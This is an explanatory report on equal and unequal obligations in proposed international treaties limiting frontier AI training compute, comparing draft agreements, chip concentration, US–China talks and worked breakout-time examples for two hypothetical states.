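# Equal and Unequal Obligations in International Agreements on Frontier AI Compute

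## What would an agreement on AI compute limit, and whom would it bind?

An international agreement on frontier AI compute would be a treaty committing states to report, supervise or forbid the use of very large amounts of computing power to train AI systems. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the time, and a frontier developer is a company or institution that trains models at or near that level. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits training compute. Researchers have published drafts, and the United States and China have opened a dialogue on AI risks, but it has not yet produced such a limit.

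A treaty limiting AI compute could set the same limits for every state or give states different duties, rights or timetables. The choice is awkward because a few countries hold most of the computing power and most countries hold almost none. Nobody can yet observe whether equal or unequal terms would last longer or cause less resentment in AI, so the evidence has to come from draft treaties, models of rivalry, older treaties on weapons and the environment, and experiments on fairness.

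### Training compute and thresholds

To train a model, a developer runs data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform during this process. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

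An inspector who knows nothing about the model can estimate its total training compute from the hardware. Analysts measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A real training run might achieve 40% of that, so ten thousand H100s running for 100 days would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 would need roughly 2,700 years to do the same. The hardware gives only an upper limit, since the chips may have spent some of those days on other work.

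A training compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a run triggers a duty. The duty can be fairly light. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the dangers. It can also be a ban. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime that prohibits training above a set threshold, building on a draft agreement from 2025. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, so his paper is partly advocacy, but it is useful on the mechanics:

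- States prohibit training runs above the threshold.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where hardware checks show whether anyone is running prohibited training.
- They track chip production, so that new chips go only to those data centres.
- They restrict research that would let developers get around the threshold.
- Each state does all this at home and lets other states verify it.

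Running existing models (inference) would remain legal. The regime targets training because training needs the most hardware. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. The files of the leading open models total about one terabyte, small enough to copy easily. Once a dangerous model exists, a state that deleted every copy might still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

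FLOP are only an imperfect proxy for capability, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level. Barnett collects estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. Two years after the 10,000-chip run above, about 1,100 H100s could produce an equally capable model in 100 days at the low estimate, and three could at the high estimate. The high estimate may well be wrong, but even at the low one, the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold or slow algorithmic research. A limit that affected only a few companies at signing could then apply to universities and smaller states within a few years.

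### Why count chips rather than algorithms or researchers?

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of these chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the specialised memory comes mainly from South Korea. Barnett thinks this concentration is the main reason states could track new production. He thinks a new method that doesn't need a giant factory is unlikely in the near term, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

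Chips that sellers have already shipped are harder to find. It helps that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But smuggled chips leave no formal record, and a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile beforehand. A government may also refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its military data centres, even if it is hiding nothing there. If the parties did not trust the monitoring devices, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would be convincing, but the parties would lose the income from running permitted models.

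Algorithms are even harder to inspect, because people can share an idea that halves the cost of training in a conversation. Barnett suggests that states could register researchers and interview them regularly. He sees some hope in the small number of people who can advance the frontier, because their colleagues might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. But researchers can move to a country that does not cooperate, and a state has no easy way to show that it runs no classified programme. If AI systems come to do the research, interviews will reveal much less.

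An agreement would probably limit something inspectors can count, as a proxy for what the parties fear. That choice alone would affect states unequally, because the duty would fall on the states where the chips are located.

### Who holds the chips?

Public figures on each country's share of AI computing power are estimates. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. Private companies owned about 80%. The dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese clusters are the hardest to document, so the shares are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) surveyed the large cloud companies for *AI Compute Sovereignty* and found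 AI chips for public rental in only about thirty countries. Construction has continued rapidly since both counts, so the shares may have changed.

Frontier AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Only a few firms elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, train large general-purpose models.

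Chip production is distributed differently again, and China is trying to increase its share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy under licence, because China was building its own supply, and that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but Trump said the same day that China will make its own chips if the United States does not sell it any, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A treaty that relied on today's few factories would have to cope with more of them later, most likely in China.

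A chip may also be in a different country from the company that owns it or the customer that rents it. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. If a Chinese developer trained a model on American-owned chips in a third country, a treaty with national ceilings would have to specify which country's ceiling the training run counted against, and any choice would favour some parties over others.

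### From the treaty to the developer

A treaty binds states, not companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, so each government would have to pass a law, or use an existing one, to require the developers and data centres under its jurisdiction to comply. Before the United States could join, two thirds of the Senate would normally have to consent.

Obligations can therefore be unequal in the treaty itself, if the parties accept different limits, or in how each state applies it, even if all have signed the same text. One government might impose criminal penalties and station inspectors in data centres, while another accepts a company's written assurance that it is complying. A third might exempt its army or a favoured company. A treaty could also set different national ceilings while each state treats all its developers alike. A developer that complains of unfair terms may have a grievance against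 its own government rather than the treaty.

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that a company which holds back a model gives its competitors an advantage, and that a state which holds back its companies does the same for rival states. Domestic law can solve this problem for companies within one country, but only an agreement that others can check solves it for states. Each state has to control its own developers and be able to show other states that it does, which is why Barnett pairs domestic enforcement with international verification.

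### Uniform, asymmetric and graduated obligations

Three kinds of duty come up constantly in this subject. The examples here are invented.

- A uniform obligation is a duty written identically for every party, whatever its size, wealth or capability. Example: "No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP on its territory."
- An asymmetric obligation differs between named parties or classes of parties. Example: the United States and China may train up to 10²⁶ FLOP under inspection, while all other parties stop at 10²⁴. If the others accept this in exchange for something, such as guaranteed access to the resulting models, the whole is an asymmetric bargain.
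- A graduated obligation has the same end point for everyone but different timetables, or help on the way. Example: every party must put all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring, the richest by 2028 and the rest by 2032, with a common fund to pay for the equipment.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP sets the same rule for every country, but its effects differ. It prohibits nothing that a country without a large data centre could currently do, while it could end the main business of several large companies in the United States. A small state might still see its own burden as heavier if the ban denies it opportunities that the leading states have already enjoyed. "Equal" can therefore mean identical wording, equal burdens on the parties, or equal resulting security, and people who argue about fair terms often have different meanings in mind.

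### What counts as stability, and as resentment?

Stability means the degree to which states join an agreement, comply with it and stay in it. An agreement can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, five members might comply fully with a strict ceiling while a sixth state, outside the agreement, builds whatever it likes. A ceiling so high that nobody plans to reach it would do well on all three but achieve nothing. For compute, the holdouts matter more than their number suggests. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might handle a few non-cooperating states, but that enough untracked hardware in their hands could make the tracking unworkable. The number of members is therefore a poor measure on its own. It also matters how much of the world's compute the members hold and whether the main rivals are among them.

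Resentment is a grievance at unequal treatment itself, apart from the material cost of the duty. Nobody can measure a state's feelings, and governments exaggerate them when it helps in a negotiation, so the useful evidence is behaviour. Four signs are reasonably visible:

- public protest at unequal status
- refusal of a deal that would leave the state better off
- the founding of rival institutions
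- withdrawal from an agreement that the departing state justifies by its inequality

Protest is the weakest sign that a state resents unequal obligations, because a state gives up nothing by making a speech and may only want better terms. Turning down a profitable deal is stronger evidence because it requires a sacrifice, but an outsider first has to establish that the deal was profitable and that the state believed the promises. Creating rival institutions and withdrawing from an agreement also require sacrifices, but states can have other motives for both. A government that has already decided to leave for military reasons can cite inequality as a more respectable reason. Resentment also need not make an agreement unstable, since a state can complain for decades and stay.

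### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The United States and China, which hold most of the compute, first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new series in September 2026. China's commerce ministry confirmed a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' existing trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After a summit in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

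Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring developers' duties into the talks, but not compute.

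On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). The next day in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. The two statements are compatible if he objects to global rules but accepts bilateral ones. In that case, the guardrails might bind the two leading powers equally and give other states no say.

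Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a broader account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

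The obligations the two sides have agreed to so far are roughly symmetrical and light. An incident channel requires neither side to give up a chip or a model. In September, Reddy ranked incident communication as the most feasible area of cooperation, mentioned common testing standards and identity checks on users of powerful models as further options, and thought limits on capability unlikely. The United States has also said openly that it wants to stay ahead. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing China's "strangulation" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An equal ceiling on compute would be hard to reconcile with the American wish for a lead in AI, unless the United States came to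 fear the technology more than it fears China.

The Taiwanese news site UDN gave 27 November as the date of the second dialogue in the new series in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so any talk of guardrails at the summit will have to share time with rare earths and export controls.

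## What do the existing proposals ask of each state?

Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no limit on compute, so the detailed texts come from researchers and campaigners. Six proposals published between 2023 and 2025 cover most of the range. Three would forbid training above a fixed number of FLOP, and three would allow it under supervision. Most read like templates for governments that already want a treaty, but they are still useful because anyone drafting a whole treaty has to decide who grants permission, who sends the inspectors and what happens to a state that stays out.

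### A cap written for everyone

The longest draft comes from Barnett's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, by which they mean an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades. Every party accepts the same limits, for its government as well as its companies:

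- A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its plans, open its code and data to the agreement's officials, use only approved methods and wait for written permission.
- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- A model that already existed when the agreement began may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The ceiling is low enough that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have only about 11 billion parameters, by the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. It is also below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

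The agreement enforces the ceiling by regulating hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared cluster just under the 16-H100 limit could therefore train a small model, but training an illegal one would take too long to be practical.

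Each state has 120 days to find and register its clusters and must then update the register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

A common ceiling on training favours whoever already has strong models. Owners can keep running models they trained before the agreement, and they need not give other parties access. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A country without such a model could not train one while the limit lasted, whereas American and Chinese companies would keep theirs. Many of these models are free to download, which reduces the disadvantage, but the leading American companies do not offer their strongest models for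 download. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of the United States' technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same FLOP limits, the same 16-chip limit and much of the same wording. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The 16-chip limit is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. The main difference between the two proposals is who holds power.

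The idea of a common cap predates both drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and compulsory safeguards above 10²¹, for both civilian and military systems. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so on a literal reading it would have outlawed running GPT-4, which was already on sale. For verification, states would report their own large concentrations of chips and later negotiate a protocol for outside inspectors.

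*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than those in domestic rules. The threshold largely determines which countries a treaty affects. The Biden administration's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect only a few companies, while sixteen H100s would exceed 10²¹ FLOP in less than a day.

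### Two vetoes or fifteen votes

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the MIRI agreement. Both must agree before the Council acts, and either can veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the secretariat that does the day-to-day work. The Council appoints the head of the secretariat, sets the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. It can also amend the agreement by itself, and it has to consider amendments recommended by other parties but doesn't have to adopt them. It may invite states to its debates without giving them a vote, and it may admit new members, though Scher and colleagues deliberately leave open who those would be.

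If the French company Mistral wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, it would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at its data centre. Either could refuse or insist on changes. The secretariat would pass everything it learned about the run to both governments, whose own companies compete with Mistral. For a run of the same size, OpenAI would need a Chinese inspector's consent and DeepSeek would need an American's, so the two powers would be on equal terms, but France would have no say over either company.

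Enforcement is unequal in the same way. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Any other state could only influence who inspects it, because it must approve the team. A formal finding of a violation also needs consensus. The two powers would still be watched by each other's intelligence services, which the agreement forbids them to obstruct, but smaller states would have to rely on two rivals to police each other. If the United States and China agreed to relax the rules for themselves, the other states could protest or leave, but they would lose their chips if they left.

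Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of existing power. They argue that no AI agreement is viable without the United States and China, that a small council can react quickly, and that both governments will insist on verification based on their own analysis. The two countries would also pay the regular budget. The plan still depends on all other countries, because without global enforcement, Scher and colleagues estimate, an American–Chinese deal would hold only until the next-closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

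Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once governments understand the danger. Those that join would get access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant states would face sanctions. The authors have little evidence for this guess about how governments would react to rules that two other governments control. Taiwan, which makes most of the AI chips, would not formally be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

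The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty spreads power much more widely. Each party has one vote in a conference that adopts the budget and elects ten members of a fifteen-seat council for two-year terms. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats, but without the veto they have there. A majority can order a challenge inspection.

An exemption from the FLOP limits needs two thirds of the votes, so the ten elected members could pass one against all five permanent members, provided the agency's head considered the activity safe. Any single party, however small, can block an amendment by voting against it. The agency keeps the details of a training run confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every party. If the agency does not respond to a developer's report within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend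 the deadline. All parties share the costs on a scale like the UN's.

Even the fifteen-seat council would retain some inequality, because Britain and France would have permanent seats while India, Japan and the Netherlands would not, even though the Netherlands is home to ASML. The larger problem is probably that the United States would have to let other states vote on whether to inspect its data centres. Trump prefers guardrails agreed with Xi alone, so his administration would presumably find the two-member council easier to accept. Most other governments would probably prefer the fifteen-seat council.

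### A laboratory above the limit

Both drafts allow exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. In the MIRI draft, the secretariat grants these exceptions, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. Neither draft reserves an exception for a particular country or institution.

In *Taking Control*, a 2023 policy paper related to the compute-cap treaty, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as a human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only the consortium could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

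Miotti's treaty commits the parties to negotiate an international agency that would enforce the cap and do research on highly powerful systems. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

One objection is that a danger grave enough to justify a worldwide ban cannot be left to a privileged group, because a model above the threshold might escape human control in a consortium's laboratory too. Similarly, Scher and colleagues reject licensing and joint projects as ways to build superintelligence soon because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. Other states would also worry that, if the research succeeded, the consortium's members would control a technology that everyone else had promised not to build.

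Supporters can reply that somebody has to learn how to control powerful systems, and that this may require having one to study. If so, one supervised site is better than ten competing ones. Inspectors have a single place to watch, there are fewer copies of the model to steal, and the researchers are not rushed by competition from rival laboratories.

This reply depends on whether the research needs new models above the limit. The MIRI agreement would leave 50 to 100 existing models above the limit in use and allow exceptions for safety evaluations, so a good deal of control research could continue without a consortium. But methods that work on these models might fail on much stronger ones, and someone would eventually have to test them there. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as a possible condition for lifting the ban, so the disagreement is partly about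 timing.

A single site does more to reduce the risk of an accident than to reassure the states left outside. Those states would want to know who could join, who would direct the work and who would receive the results. Miotti's treaty contains only a promise to collaborate in good faith on sharing the benefits of safe AI.

Another draft from 2023, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would limit the laboratory as well. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory's limit would be 250 times everyone else's.

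### Chips and markets in exchange for regulation

Without restrictions on non-members, a state could refuse to join and build what the members have given up. Under both the MIRI agreement and the book's treaty, members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Members also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The industry reached 28 nanometres more than a decade ago, so this rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Under the MIRI agreement, non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues say that members could stop this too.

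The two drafts also authorise force. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, any member may sabotage the effort or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware by military means. The other members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Both drafts presume that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, and both allow action against non-members, so the limits would in effect apply to states that never signed. Any state could be a target under these terms, but an attack on a data centre in the United States is much harder to imagine than one in a small country without nuclear weapons.

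A party may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but before leaving it must hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. This duty is the same for every party, yet it is hard to see who could make the United States surrender most of the world's AI hardware, while a small state might have little choice but to comply.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts access to chips at the centre of his scheme. The initials refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He does not propose a fixed ban on large training runs. Instead, a government that wants the newest chips must regulate its own developers, who would have to:

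- notify it before a frontier run, which he puts at about 10²⁶ FLOP
- assess the risks in advance
- protect their models from theft
- submit to independent tests

An International AI Agency would check that the government did this properly. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that had passed this check.

Belfield expects the compute threshold to rise over time so that it continues to affect only a few companies, while Miotti expects his to fall as algorithms improve. Under Belfield's proposal, most countries would never reach the threshold, and the treaty would affect them mainly by placing a condition on their imports.

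Belfield thinks the leverage is strong because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item under nuclear export controls. A state also could not rely on a stockpile for long, since chips become outdated within a few years. The restriction is much narrower than the one in the MIRI agreement. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

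Belfield acknowledges that critics could say, as they have said of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that the agreement unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He adds that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a limit on their purchases, since they import many advanced chips and had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. China could see the whole scheme as another hostile measure. Belfield replies that American export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, and that certification would at least offer it a way to regain access.

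That answer is weaker now than in 2024. Licensed H200s are on offer and China's domestic supply is growing, so China has less reason to accept foreign certification to get chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Even if he was right, a treaty meant to last for decades can't rely on China continuing to need foreign chips.

China would also have little influence over the standards. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, partly because they fear Chinese espionage and partly because China objects to the export controls. His paper also explores another institution, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together at highly secure sites. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large companies or single states. This is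 another version of the argument for supervised sites, but it would exclude China, one of the two main rivals, at least until the later agreements with adversaries that Belfield envisages.

An older scheme uses trade more broadly. According to Scholefield and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed that an International AI Organisation certify whole jurisdictions. States would require firms to hold a licence for training above a threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested level, and computing providers could turn away unlicensed firms. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Any jurisdiction that met the common standard would keep its access to the market, whether it was an ally or a rival of the leading powers.

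Some evidence supports using trade in this way. A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That finding is about treaties in general, and a trade penalty only works if the market behind it is large. Staying out would be very costly if both the United States and China joined, but if only one joined, other states could sell to the one that had not. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so each state would decide for itself how to handle military training runs.

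Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. The paper leaves the best level for the threshold to further research. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover private and public developers, both civilian and military, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

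The same rule would apply to every state, but their institutes differ. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, only the EU and a few countries had one, and China had no official national institute. They also point out that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on developers in its own jurisdiction, because these tests require security clearance and deep access to the model. Other countries would then have to accept its results, and regional institutes would help states that lack the expertise. No test can yet certify that a model is safe, as the British institute has said of its own work, so much would depend on judgment. Chinese and American officials might reasonably doubt each other's institutes when those institutes clear models from their own countries.

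### Equal limits, unequal control

| Proposal | Limit | Exempt | Who decides | Who faces inspection | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; permission needed above 10²²; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Use of existing models; approved exceptions | United States and China, each with a veto | All parties, but the two powers can block challenge inspections of themselves | AI chips and chip-making equipment; they also risk attack if they exceed the limits |
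| Book treaty (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | Same | Use of existing models; exceptions by two-thirds vote | Fifteen-seat council with five permanent members and no vetoes | All parties; a majority can order a challenge inspection | Same |
| Compute cap (Miotti) with the consortium | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; safeguards above 10²¹ | The consortium | Yearly conference of the parties, later an agency | States report their own hardware; outside inspection is left to negotiation | No chip or trade penalty |
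| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Regulation of frontier runs, about 10²⁶ FLOP and rising | Smaller runs and ordinary chips | An agency, probably of American allies | States that want certification; chip suppliers | The most advanced AI chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits above a compute threshold | Runs below the threshold | Network of safety institutes | Developers above the threshold | Their review suggests shared technology and trade as incentives to join |
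| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Licence above 10²⁴ FLOP | Military AI | International AI Organisation | Jurisdictions that want certification | Trade in AI products with certified states |

The MIRI agreement and the book's treaty set the same limits for every member but give some members more power over decisions, which can lead to unequal limits later. This imbalance is far greater in the MIRI agreement. Its Council controls exceptions to the ceiling and can cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. It must also approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members. If India wanted to build an AI chip factory with imported machines, the United States or China could block it because India might one day withdraw. A state that joins because the limits are equal would be relying on those two governments to keep them equal.

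Miotti's treaty on its own is close to equal in both its limits and its decision-making. No state has a special limit, and a conference of all the parties reviews the threshold every year. Decision-making is not fully equal because parties report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. Adding the consortium makes the arrangement unequal in both respects, unless every party can join the consortium and vote in it.

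Belfield's plan is also unequal in both respects, at least in the form he considers most likely. Only certified states could buy chips for frontier training, and American allies would judge which states qualified. A version with China in the agency would be much closer to a common standard.

Trager and colleagues' scheme and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty are harder to classify. They hold every member to the same standard, but few states have a regulator or institute capable of applying it. How unequal decision-making would be depends on unsettled questions, such as who would write the standards and whether a small country could challenge a US or Chinese decision.

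## Does the same compute limit weigh equally on unequal states and developers?

Under a treaty that gives every party the same limit and the same vote, one party could still lose far more than another by signing, and could break the limit far more quickly. Suppose two states, Alder and Birch, join a treaty that forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Alder has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and Birch has 50,000. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

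Suppose one of them attempts a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Alder's chips together perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so the run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Birch's chips would need 50 million seconds, or about 579 days. These figures assume that a state can use every chip it owns for a single run. That would be hard in practice, especially for Alder, whose chips are probably spread over many sites. Real breakout times would therefore be longer, but Alder would still finish well before Birch.

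Birch would have to cheat undetected for more than a year and a half, while Alder could finish between two quarterly inspections. Whether a month's warning is enough depends on the response window, the time other states have to respond to a breakout before it gives a decisive advantage.

The cap also restricts Alder much more than Birch. Without it, Alder could use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 100-day run, 35 times the cap, while Birch could use 1.7 × 10²⁶, less than twice the cap. But Alder can still do about 126 runs of the maximum legal size each year, while Birch can do six. Alder therefore keeps most of its advantage if progress comes mainly from trying out many training methods, but loses most of the benefit of its extra chips if progress comes mainly from making single runs larger.

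### Four kinds of equal limit

A treaty could also limit chips, by giving each state the same ceiling, cutting every state's stock by the same percentage or fixing a ratio between the states' stocks. The table compares these rules for Alder and Birch, assuming the ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP stays in force. Breakout is the number of days each state would need to complete the forbidden 10²⁷ FLOP run using all its permitted chips.

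| Rule | Alder's chips | Birch's chips | Alder's breakout | Birch's breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per-run cap only | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 29 days | 579 days |
| Equal ceiling of 50,000 chips | 50,000 | 50,000 | 579 days | 579 days |
| Equal ceiling of 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 50,000, may grow to 200,000 | 145 days | 579 days, falling to 145 |
| Equal cut of 50% | 500,000 | 25,000 | 58 days | 1,157 days |
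| Fixed ratio of 5 to 1 | 500,000 | 50,000, may grow to 100,000 | 58 days | 579 days, falling to 289 |

An equal ceiling of 50,000 chips would give both states the same breakout time, but Alder would lose 95% of its chips, worth about $30 billion at $31,000 each, roughly the 2025 price of an H100. Birch would lose only the right to expand. A ceiling of 200,000 would take fewer chips from Alder and give Birch room to grow, but if Birch used that room, both states would be less than five months from a forbidden model. A ceiling of 1,000,000 would take no chips from either state today and would leave Alder's breakout time at 29 days.

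The ceiling works only if the surplus chips are gone. If Alder unplugged them and kept them in a warehouse, its breakout time would be 29 days plus however long it took to reconnect them. Concealment also helps the larger state more. Suppose each state kept the 50,000 chips it was allowed and also hid a number equal to 5% of its original stock. Alder would have 50,000 hidden chips, as many as Birch's entire original stock, and its breakout time would fall from 579 days to 289. Birch would have 2,500, and its breakout time would fall only to 551. Inspections that missed the same share of chips in both states would therefore give Birch much less security than Alder.

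A 50% cut affects the two states unequally, although it seems fair because each gives up the same proportion of its chips. Alder loses 500,000 chips, worth about $16 billion, and Birch loses 25,000, worth about $800 million. The cut doubles both states' breakout times, so Birch gets another month's warning of a breakout by Alder. But Birch still has only a twentieth as many chips as Alder, and its largest possible 100-day run falls to 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the legal cap. A percentage cut also rewards a state for buying chips before the treaty's reference date. If Alder doubled its stock before that date and then halved it, it would comply without giving up any of the chips it has now.

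A fixed ratio of 5 to 1, with Alder at 500,000, requires Alder to give up as much as the 50% cut does but lets Birch double its stock. Birch's breakout time then falls to 289 days, which Alder may dislike. The ratio is a large concession by Alder, since today's is 20 to 1. But it also departs from the legal equality of states, because it formally bars Birch from ever catching up, as the naval treaty of 1922 did to Japan with its lower quota of battleships.

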